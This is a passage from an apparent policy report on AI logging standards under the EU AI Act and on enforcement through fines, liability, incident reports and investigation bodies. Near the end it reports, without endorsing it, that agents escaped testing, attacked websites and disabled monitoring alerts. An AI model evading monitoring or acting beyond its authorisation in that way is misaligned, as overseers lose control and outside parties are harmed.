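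The 2022 draft already contained the three purposes of logging and the list of what logs for remote biometric systems must contain, nearly as they now stand in Article 12. Changes to the legal text therefore don't explain why the committees took so long.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| After November 2022 | The expert proposes formats and schemas |
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards for the AI Act |
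| March 2024 | ISO registers its logging project |
| April 2024 | The European committee begins its own |
| February 2025 | Due date for the European draft's public enquiry |
| November 2025 | The Commission proposes to defer the high-risk rules |
| May 2026 | The European draft reaches public enquiry |
| July 2026 | The deferral becomes law |
| May 2027 | Planned publication of the European standard |
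| December 2027 | Logging duties begin for uses such as credit scoring |

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* gives 15 March 2024 as its registration date, ten months after the Commission's request. Preliminary work may have filled some of that gap. The European draft then reached public enquiry more than fifteen months late, according to the dates in CEN's entry, despite the emergency measures of October 2025. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) gave 23 January 2026 as the expected start of the enquiry. It started four months later, after the committee had moved transparency and human oversight into separate documents.

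Commission officials told the European committee in November 2025 that the delays were largely due to a shortage of technical expertise. The documents also depend on one another. The logging draft relies on the risk management standard, whose drafters in December 2025 were still working through more than 400 requests to reconsider decisions on comments.

That same November, the Commission proposed that the high-risk rules should start to apply only once standards and other support were ready. Legislators set fixed dates instead, but cited the late standards as a reason for the deferral. Other requested standards were also late, and there is no sign that the logging drafts alone would have forced the delay. Still, the deferral gave companies that would rather not keep logs sixteen more months before they had to.

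Fixed dates are better than the original proposal, under which the date a law took effect would have depended partly on the committee's progress. A company with experts on the committee and little wish to comply would have had a reason to work slowly. A law shouldn't create that incentive, even though nobody has shown that any company deliberately delayed the work.

### How ISO and the European committees divide the work

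Smith explains that under the Vienna Agreement, ISO leads when technical experts already agree about a problem, and the European committee works alongside it or builds on its text. For logging, a working group on foundational standards in ISO's AI committee writes the international text. In Europe, the work falls to JTC 21, the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC. Its working group on engineering handles the ISO text, and its working group on societal aspects writes the European draft.

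The arrangement gives firms outside Europe a standard they can use without adopting EU law. A firm that sells its loan agent in Canada and Germany may need only one log. But ISO's members include countries with no stake in the AI Act, so the ISO standard can't settle what Article 12 requires. Europe needs the second document for that, and has to wait for the ISO standard first.

The expert had proposed the schemas for the main text of a European standard, but the ISO draft put the information model in an optional annex. In the German listing for CEN's edition of the 2026 ISO text, the scope description no longer mentions an information model. That may be only an editorial change, but it is a discouraging sign for investigators who want to read two firms' logs with the same program.

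### Who takes part

About 200 people from 22 countries registered for JTC 21's meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, according to ETUC. Consumers, trade unions and small businesses had representatives there, as did Equinet (a network of equality bodies) and the 5Rights Foundation, which campaigns for children's rights online. The public may comment during an enquiry without joining a national standards body.

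Critics of private standard-setting accept that outsiders may attend meetings, but object that companies can afford to attend every one. The work takes years, and somebody has to pay for the experts' time. Orgalim, which represents Europe's technology industries, has asked for tax incentives for companies that take part, which suggests that even companies find it expensive. A consumer group with one AI specialist can't answer hundreds of comments on several drafts at once. Only national standards bodies have a final vote, so a trade union has none, however good its argument. Drafts are also confidential while the committee works on them, which makes it hard for outsiders to know when to object.

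The main reply is that the companies have the expertise. An official who has never run an agent may not know that resetting its software environment can erase part of a log, as happened at OpenAI. Bisconti and Galisai add that without standards, every provider would have to invent its own proof of adequacy, and assessors would struggle to compare the results. The companies' expertise is a good reason to include their engineers on the committee, but it doesn't justify letting them outnumber everyone else. Publicly funding consumer and civil rights experts to take part would help more than inviting them to comment again.

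Speed and broad participation also conflict, because a well-staffed company will cope with a two-week deadline much better than a charity. JTC 21's new calendar sets strict time limits for resolving comments. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, wants standards on time but warns that faster procedures must not weaken inclusiveness or transparency.

### Technical committees and fundamental rights

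A more basic objection is that a technical committee has no mandate to decide how far the law protects people. It can choose between two timestamp formats, but whether a refused applicant should be able to find out why is not a technical question. The European draft partly decides that question, because its note on Article 12 defines traceability by what an authority or the provider must be able to verify. Legislators had named the purposes of logging but hadn't written that definition.

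Standards bodies can reply that the Commission checks their work. It has promised to assess each requested standard both before public enquiry and before publishing the standard's reference. By December 2025 it had told the drafters of the AI cybersecurity standard that their text wasn't yet fit to give a presumption of conformity, and they were rewriting it.

But the Commission can check a draft only against the law and its own request. Article 12 requires traceability "appropriate" to a system's purpose, so a draft that ignores the applicant may pass. ANEC wants the Commission to write clearer requests and to replace the outside consultants who now check drafts with a permanent team from several disciplines. Clearer requests would probably help more, because a committee can include a question at the start much more easily than it can add it after a late rejection.

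### Paying to read a standard with legal effect

Anyone who wants to read CEN's full 24-page logging draft has to buy it. Sales help fund standards bodies, but a harmonised standard also affects people who never buy it. If the loan agent follows the standard, for example, the applicant's lawyer will want to know what it requires.

Two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, took the Commission to court after it refused to give them copies of harmonised standards, including some on toy safety. On 5 March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled in their favour. Kanevskaia's summary of the reasoning in *Is it really all about the money?* is that such standards form part of EU law once EU legislation incorporates them, so people should have free access to them.

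Euronews (2024) reported that CEN and CENELEC considered their copyright unaffected by the result, while the groups' lawyers said the European system would need "a full reset". That reset has not happened. National standards bodies set up platforms for access to the texts, according to IBF Solutions' *New ruling in the case of 'Free access to harmonised standards'*.

ISO and IEC sued the European Commission in December 2024 over the release of their standards (Official Journal of the European Union, *Case T-631/24*, 2025). They argue that the Commission should have consulted them, and that it never properly assessed whether there was an overriding public interest in releasing international standards, as opposed to harmonised ones.

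In April 2026 the court decided a related case about cigarettes. An EU directive limits their emissions and refers to ISO methods for measuring them, and a Dutch anti-smoking foundation wanted the authorities to enforce the limits. According to the CJEU's press release, access to those ISO standards must be "general, effective, without charge and non-discriminatory", and the EU must bear the cost. CEN and CENELEC (2026) welcomed this judgment too, again noting that the court had left copyright alone.

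Neither judgment clearly gives the public access to the logging drafts. Both concern standards with legal effect, which a draft lacks, so free access may come only after the chance to change the text has passed. The European standard should fall under the 2024 ruling once the Commission publishes the reference. The ISO text is a harder case because the AI Act doesn't name it, whereas the tobacco directive named its measuring methods. But the European standard requires readers to consult the ISO text, so an applicant's lawyer could argue that the same principle applies, since nobody could check conformity without it.

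Copyright would still matter to engineers, because an open-source project that wants to copy a log schema into its code needs more than permission to read it on a platform. If public money paid for the drafting, the standards bodies could release the schema for anyone to reuse.

### Common specifications written by the Commission

Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission bypass the standards committees by adopting common specifications, which are detailed technical requirements in an EU legal act. A provider that follows them gets the same presumption of conformity. The Commission must first have requested a standard. It may then act if nobody accepted the request, or if the resulting standard is late, doesn't fit the request or doesn't adequately address fundamental rights. In addition, no reference to a standard covering the requirement may have been published, and none may be expected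 within a reasonable period.

Logging meets some of these conditions. The standard is late, and a consumer group could argue that a definition of traceability that leaves out the affected person neglects fundamental rights. But publication is planned for May 2027, so the Commission might have to accept that this is soon enough. Common specifications were also late by July 2026, when the deferral became law.

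A common specification would be free to read, and an elected parliament could question the people responsible for it. But if JTC 21 can't find enough people who understand AI logging, the Commission may not either, and it would probably end up consulting the same companies. Providers would also face a change of rules if JTC 21 finished its harmonised standard later, because the Commission would then have to repeal the parts of the specification that the standard covers.

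The Commission has become keener on common specifications in general. KAN's *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives*, from a German body that represents workplace safety in standardisation, notes that the Commission now links them to competitiveness. In 2025 the Commission proposed using them more widely in product law. The text, available from the Danish parliament's Europaudvalget (2025), lists more than 3,600 harmonised standards in use, and the Commission could hardly write all of those itself. *Common Specifications*, from Sweden's trade board Kommerskollegium, would keep the tool for well-defined exceptions and add safeguards for openness and legitimacy. Logging seems a reasonable exception, provided the specification is short.

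### NIST's work on agents

NIST has no power to make companies follow its guidance. Its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), launched in February, has three parts. NIST brings companies together and looks for gaps in existing standards, so it can write voluntary guidelines for industry to build on. It works with open-source groups on the protocols that agents use, with funding from the US National Science Foundation. It also researches agents' security and how to establish their identity.

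*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continues a NIST series on how agents identify themselves and get permission to act. None of this is a logging standard, but if the identity work leads to a common identifier, a log could show who authorised a tool call. That could help a credit bureau find out who is behind a valid key.

NIST can also move quickly. In October 2026, three months after the attack on Hugging Face, it published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* with two US security agencies, the NSA and CISA. One of the document's ten voluntary practices is to collect, retain and analyse evidence. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, so only some of them would be relevant to a bank.

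Other countries may hesitate to adopt NIST's work because the initiative's stated aims include "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier", which is hard to reconcile with writing neutral rules. Its engineering could still be useful abroad, since ISO or CEN could adopt a good identifier regardless of who developed it.

### Open groups and AI companies

OpenTelemetry shows that engineers can write a usable standard without an official mandate. Anyone can read its field names and software can adopt them immediately, which CEN can't offer. But its defaults leave out prompts and tool results, which suits engineers but leaves the loan applicant without a record of either. Engineers may also drop features that regulators need. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers deprecated its logging feature in a single release, which was probably sound engineering but would have disrupted any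 regulation that depended on that feature.

AI companies know the most about their own systems and, acting together, could change them without waiting for a committee. But the logs may expose their own conduct, so they might try to limit what is recorded. The brokerage industry's trade association, for example, asked the SEC to exclude AI inputs and outputs from record-keeping altogether. Companies could sensibly agree on how to pass a trace from one firm's agent to another's, but they shouldn't decide whether an outsider can read it.

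### Questions from public bodies, fields from engineers

These strengths suggest splitting the work. Public bodies would decide which questions people must be able to answer from a log, who needs the answers, and how long to keep the log. Engineers would decide which fields and formats make those answers possible. Each group has left things out when doing the other's job. Legislators omitted the model version and the matching threshold when they listed the contents of a biometric log, and a committee wrote down the question traceability is meant to help answer without mentioning the person affected.

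US agencies have made a start on the public half. *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (Zorz, 2026) describes advice to federal agencies that centers on whether they could use their logs when an attack hits. The October practices define a "control incident" as one in which an agent, without instruction from its operator or an attacker, takes significant actions against its operator's controls. To apply that definition, an investigator needs every instruction the agent received, including any hidden in a web page. Engineers can work out from the definition which fields to log, so the agencies didn't have to list them.

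The traceability levels in CEN's European draft are a good test of the split. The committee wrote the rule that ties log retention to irreversible harm, but left each provider to decide whether the rule applies. The software firm would therefore pay for extra storage if it judged a refused applicant's loss to be irreversible.

A public body should set a single retention period for AI logs across all consumer lending. A financial supervisor could require banks and their suppliers to keep the main facts of a refusal for as long as the applicant can sue. Competing firms would then keep records for the same period, and none could save money by playing down harm to justify a shorter one.

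The committee's rule is still a better starting point than the legislators' flat six months. It would be sensible to keep its principle and have public bodies apply it by setting a retention period for each use. Bisconti and Galisai propose a similar arrangement for AI standards, with common methods for all systems and separate thresholds for each sector. They point out that logging good enough for a shop's chatbot would not support a forensic audit of a police system.

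A common specification couldn't do all of this, because Article 41 covers requirements for the system itself, such as the ability to log, and the duties to keep logs are in a different part of the Act. The Commission could use a specification to set the questions, but a longer minimum retention period would have to come from sector rules or an amendment.

The split also fails if public bodies hand over their questions and never check the fields. In Zhu and Pu's experiment, removing one field, the agent's choice of reference, made a fault impossible to locate. A committee could drop such a field to save space without anyone outside noticing. Public bodies should therefore ask the committee to give sample logs, some with known faults, to people who hadn't run the system, and to publish how many questions they answered correctly. If nobody could answer a question from any practical log, the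 engineers should say so and the public body should change the question. That may well happen with "Why did the model refuse?", but it shouldn't happen with "Could a loan officer have stopped the refusal?", because software can record who was on duty, what authority they had and how many seconds they had to use it.

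## Who should enforce the standards, and with what powers

Even a well-chosen retention period has little effect if nobody asks a bank to produce a log. Under EU law, different bodies hold the power to ask at different stages of a system's life.

| Stage | Means of enforcement | Who holds it | What it can establish about the loan log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before sale | Conformity assessment | The provider, or an outside assessor for some systems | Whether the agent is able to log |
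| After sale | Market surveillance and fines | National authorities, or the AI Office for some systems | Whether the provider and the bank kept the log |
| After serious harm | Incident report and investigation | The provider first, then the national authority | What the agent did in that incident |
| After a claim | Disclosure orders, presumptions and sanctions | Courts | Whatever the parties dispute |

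### Checks before sale

In a conformity assessment, a provider shows that a high-risk system meets the AI Act's requirements. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) describes the two routes. Under internal control, the provider checks its own quality management and technical documentation. On the other route, a notified body, which is an outside assessor approved by a member state, checks them.

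Under Article 43 of the Act, providers of systems for credit scoring, recruitment and most other listed uses assess their own compliance through internal control. The software firm that chose not to log the items behind a credit score therefore also judges whether that choice was acceptable. Providers of biometric systems may use internal control only if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications in full. Otherwise, they must go to a notified body. Publishing the European logging standard could therefore reduce outside checks on biometric systems.

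For AI in products such as medical devices, the law governing the product largely determines how the AI is assessed. The European Union's amending regulation lets existing product assessors examine the AI as well, under certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties for such products begin, so assessors who want to continue will need approval under the AI Act.

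Buscemi and colleagues sort verification into controls, which examine an organisation's procedures, and tests, which try something out. They count checking that tamper-evident logs record a system's actions as a control, so a firm might pass it with a well-written procedure. A test would be to pick a refusal at random, give the log to someone who didn't build the agent, and ask them which model version made the decision and what score it was based on. The US lender whose tool calls lacked case numbers would have failed this test, even though it could have passed the control.

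### Fines, and what they leave out

Once a system is on sale, a market surveillance authority can demand documents, inspect premises and order a provider to correct or withdraw the product. For systems that banks use, the Act normally gives this job to the financial supervisor. Ireland has chosen its central bank, according to Bird & Bird's *EU AI Act Update*. A supervisor that already inspects banks can ask for a few loan logs on its next visit, without waiting for a complaint.

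Under *Chapter XII* of the EU AI Act, a provider or deployer that breaches its duties, including those on logs, can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, and for the slightly larger "small mid-caps", the lower figure applies. A bank with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million, and a software firm with a turnover of €4 million could be fined up to €120,000. The 2026 amendments also allow fines for breaching the duty to make written agreements with suppliers, which gives the software firm a reason to agree with the credit bureau and the model company on what they must provide.

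Giving an authority incomplete or misleading information carries a lower maximum fine, €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. A company whose log would reveal a serious breach may be tempted to risk the smaller fine. The Act partly offsets this by making cooperation a factor in setting fines. But the number of people affected and the damage they suffered are also factors, and deleting the log removes much of the evidence of both. Authorities should treat the deletion as an aggravating factor, which the Act's wording permits.

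Member states also decide whether and to what extent public bodies can be fined, so in some countries a benefits office that loses its logs might not be fined.

When a national authority asks the AI Office to act on a system it supervises, the office has up to four months to say whether it will. If an authority made such a request three months after a logged decision, the answer might come in the seventh month, when the deployer could lawfully have deleted the log. As soon as the request arrived, the office would need to use its power to order data kept.

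The fines don't compensate the applicant. Under Article 85 she can complain to the authority, which must take her complaint into account, but she can't make it investigate her case.

### Reports after serious harm

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authority in the country where they happened. Serious incidents include death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The provider must report as soon as it has established that the system probably played a part, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread infringement. A deployer that spots a serious incident must tell the provider immediately.

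A pattern of discriminatory refusals could qualify, because it would breach fundamental rights law. But the deadline depends on somebody noticing the pattern, and a bank that sees only correct-looking log entries won't know there is anything to report.

The article also doesn't fully protect evidence. It bans altering the system before informing the authorities, but doesn't expressly stop the routine deletion of logs, which an inquiry would need just as much as the unaltered system. It would be easy to add a rule that both the provider and the deployer must suspend deletion as soon as either learns of a serious incident.

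### How courts give logs force

Courts can impose costs on a company that lacks logs it should have kept. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must bring into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for harm caused by defects. It covers products that reach the market after that date. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person can't rely directly on the directive against a private company, although courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

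Once an injured person has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. The court also presumes a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. The directive's recitals mention products that lack the means to record their operation where the law requires it. A provider that ignored Article 12 could therefore face a presumption that its product was defective, as well as a fine.

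US federal courts can penalise a party more severely for losing electronic evidence if the loss was deliberate. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a party must take reasonable steps to preserve electronic information once it anticipates a lawsuit. If it doesn't, and the lost information can't be replaced, the judge may order measures to repair the harm to the other side. The harshest sanctions, such as telling jurors to assume that the lost material was unfavourable or deciding the case outright, require proof that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence.

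Epic Games' case against Google's app store shows how a default setting can lead to such a dispute. Google left employees to decide whether to keep chats that were otherwise automatically deleted after 24 hours. In 2023 the judge found that Google had failed to take reasonable steps to preserve them, and later let the jury infer that the missing chats would have hurt the company's case.

A warning letter can remove any doubt that a company should expect a lawsuit. After the attack on Hugging Face, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve all materials "relating in any way" to the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). City & State Pennsylvania (2026) reported that the demand included material on the unreleased model involved, and Forkast reported that the letter warned of sanctions. Such a letter helps protect records but doesn't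 entitle the sender to read them. Alabama issued a subpoena later in August, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

### A log deleted in month seven and a complaint in month nine

Suppose that the agent refuses the loan on 12 January 2028, the lender deletes the entries in August, and the applicant complains in October.

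If the lender isn't a bank or another institution with record-keeping duties under EU financial services law, it has probably complied with the AI Act, because it kept the log for longer than six months. An authority could argue that credit scoring requires a longer period, because applicants have years in which to sue. That argument has merit, but the lender would reasonably object that nobody had published the longer period in advance.

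A bank has to follow financial services law instead. The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to document and keep the information they used to assess a borrower, though it doesn't set a number of months. Deleting the credit record in August could breach that duty. The authority should also immediately ask the software firm for its copy, since the firm may delete it on a different schedule.

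The applicant can still ask for an explanation under Article 86, but her best claim is probably under the GDPR. It requires the lender to be able to show that the personal data it used was accurate, and it provides compensation for damage caused by a breach. Without the entries, the lender would struggle to show that 571 was the right score. She would still have to prove her loss and show that the breach caused it.

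Product liability doesn't cover a loss like hers. The directive covers death, personal injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss, discrimination or breach of privacy in themselves. If she lost a house to another buyer, that isn't damage to her property, because she never owned it. A medically certified psychological injury could count, but she would have to sue the software firm and prove that a defect in the agent caused it.

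A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, might have helped her. The Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. It would have let courts order providers and users of high-risk systems to disclose evidence in fault-based claims. If a company refused, the court could have presumed that it had breached its duty of care.

An American lender could not lawfully have deleted the records in August. Regulation B, the federal rule on equal access to credit, requires lenders to keep a consumer's application and the information used to evaluate it for 25 months after notifying the applicant of the decision. The same period applies across the whole sector, with no exception for software.

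The answer changes if the system causes physical injury. Suppose an agent ranks emergency calls and puts a stroke patient near the bottom of the list, and the delay leaves her disabled. If the ambulance service realises what happened, it must tell the provider immediately, and the provider must report it within 15 days. Investigators would then ask for the log months before it is due to be deleted.

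If nobody makes the connection until the ninth month, the patient can still sue the software firm. The Product Liability Directive covers her injury and gives her three years from when she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and who was responsible. But the ambulance service may have held the only log, and the directive's disclosure rules apply only to the parties to the case, so she would have to rely on national law to get evidence from anyone else. If the firm had a log but lawfully deleted it, a court probably wouldn't treat that as a refusal to disclose it. The court could still presume that the software was defective, or that the defect caused her injury, if technical complexity made this excessively difficult to prove and she showed that it was likely. The patient could therefore win without the log, but the loan applicant has no comparable help.

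### Authorities that exist on paper

EU countries had to appoint their authorities by 2 August 2025. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found most countries behind schedule a week before the deadline. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reported that by March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points had eight entries for 27 countries. In June the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, counted nine countries that had appointed both required kinds of authority, twelve that had done part of the work, and six that had appointed nobody.

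These counts of appointments don't show whether an authority has staff who can read an agent's trace. The logging duties don't start until December 2027, so no one can have been fined for breaking them yet. After that, each country's annual report to the Commission on its fines will offer some evidence, especially if it separates failures to keep logs from other breaches.

New York City offers an earlier test of whether such duties work. Since July 2023 it has enforced Local Law 144, under which employers that use automated tools to screen candidates must get an independent bias audit of the tool, publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for these documents at 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

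The researchers couldn't tell how many of the employers with no published audit had broken the law, because some may have had no tool that it covers. The law applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do.

The New York State Comptroller's audit of the city's enforcement, published in December 2025, found that the responsible department had received only two complaints. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. Three in four of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the right department.

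The AI Act's fines are far larger than New York's, which run from $500 to $1,500 per violation, so companies may take the Act more seriously. But relying on complaints would probably work poorly for logs. A job applicant can look for an audit on an employer's website, but nobody outside a bank can see that it has stopped logging, so an authority has to choose cases itself and ask for the log entries.

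### Does California's case against OpenAI rest on records?

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, and its case relies on logs mostly at second hand. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes its allegations "based on information and belief", a phrase plaintiffs use for things they believe but don't know directly. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) lists the complaint's figures for the agents and actions involved, which match those METR and Hugging Face had already published from the logs.

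The state cites OpenAI's own statement to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

The state also complains that OpenAI gave it too little information. It served a subpoena on 30 September and sued 47 days later. The state says OpenAI had answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and "redacted copies of a few dozen external communications". OpenAI disputes that it was secretive. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), its spokesperson says the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem. No court has yet ruled on the dispute.

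California's legal claims are unfair competition and public nuisance, so it doesn't have to show that OpenAI broke a logging rule. It still has to show what OpenAI knew and when. The best evidence of that would be internal alerts and transcripts, which a judge in the lawsuit can order OpenAI to disclose. That power looks more important than the penalties. At $2,500 per violation for each of two defendants, 80 incidents counted once each would come to $400,000. A court could count violations differently, and the state also wants an injunction and any profits from the alleged conduct.

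According to Boone, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Even an authority with a full right to the logs would learn little about a period when an agent had switched monitoring off.

Private plaintiffs start with even less information. Four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies four days before California did. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites news reports in its opening pages for incidents that include unauthorised access to an Australian government health database.

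### An investigation body with a right to logs

A permanent investigation body could investigate an incident without waiting for a lawsuit or an invitation. Congress gave America's National Transportation Safety Board the power to subpoena evidence. An AI equivalent would need the power to order logs and models preserved the day it learns of an incident, to examine them under a duty of secrecy, and to publish its findings without the company's consent.

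The short life of the US Cyber Safety Review Board is a good argument for putting those powers in a statute. The government created the board in 2022 to study major cyberattacks. It had no subpoena power, and some of its members worked for technology companies, but it still produced a harshly critical report on Microsoft in 2024. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed all its members during an investigation.

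Such a body would have time to investigate only some incidents. The Decoder reports METR's view that a full investigation could take weeks or months. At a month each, OpenAI's 80 incidents alone would occupy one team for almost seven years. The body would have to choose a few cases a year and leave the rest to companies' own reports, which it could spot-check. The transport board employs around 400 people, but an AI body could start with far fewer.

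Regulatory capture would be harder to avoid than cost. Most people who can interpret an agent's transcripts have worked for an AI company or hope to. The transport board has a similar problem. It lets manufacturers contribute experts to its investigations, but its own staff write the analysis. An AI body could do the same, and could also bar investigators from joining a company they had recently examined.

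Companies will also object on grounds of secrecy, but a controlled reading room, like the one in the OpenAI copyright case, and delayed publication of some details would address most of that concern. It is harder to decide where the body's conclusions may be used. US law keeps the transport board's reports on probable cause out of damages suits, which encourages people to talk. An AI body could have the same rule for its conclusions, as long as victims could still get the underlying logs through a court.

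Jurisdiction is the most serious difficulty. An agent running in California can break into a server in Australia within seconds. In aviation, an international convention settles which country leads an investigation and which others may take part. AI has no such agreement, so a national body could compel evidence only from companies in its jurisdiction and would depend on foreign counterparts for the rest. Matching two companies' logs was essential in the Hugging Face case.

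### Auditors and sector regulators

Routine checks need many more people, and independent auditors could do this work. The obvious objection is that the company they check pays them. Lara Groves and colleagues found other problems in New York when they interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024). The law had left key terms vague, including what made an auditor independent, and auditors had trouble getting the data they needed.

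The French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone while a German notified body, TÜV Rheinland, certified its quality system. A patient argued that TÜV would have discovered the fraud if it had checked PIP's invoices and delivery notes. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that a notified body had no general duty to examine a manufacturer's business records, although it had to act on signs that a device might not comply. An auditor of AI logs should therefore have an explicit duty to compare a sample of the log with another party's records, such as the credit bureau's. The authority should choose the auditor and the sample, and charge the audited company for the work.

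Sector regulators are the strongest candidates for ordinary cases like the loan refusal. A financial supervisor understands lending and already has power over the bank. But it may care more about the bank's solvency than about one applicant, and it may have no staff who can read a trace. Supervising the software firm is also a problem, because its agent could serve banks in ten countries and a recruiter in an eleventh, each under a different authority. The few draft national frameworks described in *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* also divided market surveillance among several bodies.

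A shared technical team could read logs for all the regulators and notice when the same fault appeared at two banks. The financial supervisor would still decide what to do about the banks, and the investigation body would take over only if the harm was severe or crossed sectors. Each of these bodies should be able to order a log to be preserved even before they agree whose case it is, because reaching agreement could easily take longer than six months.
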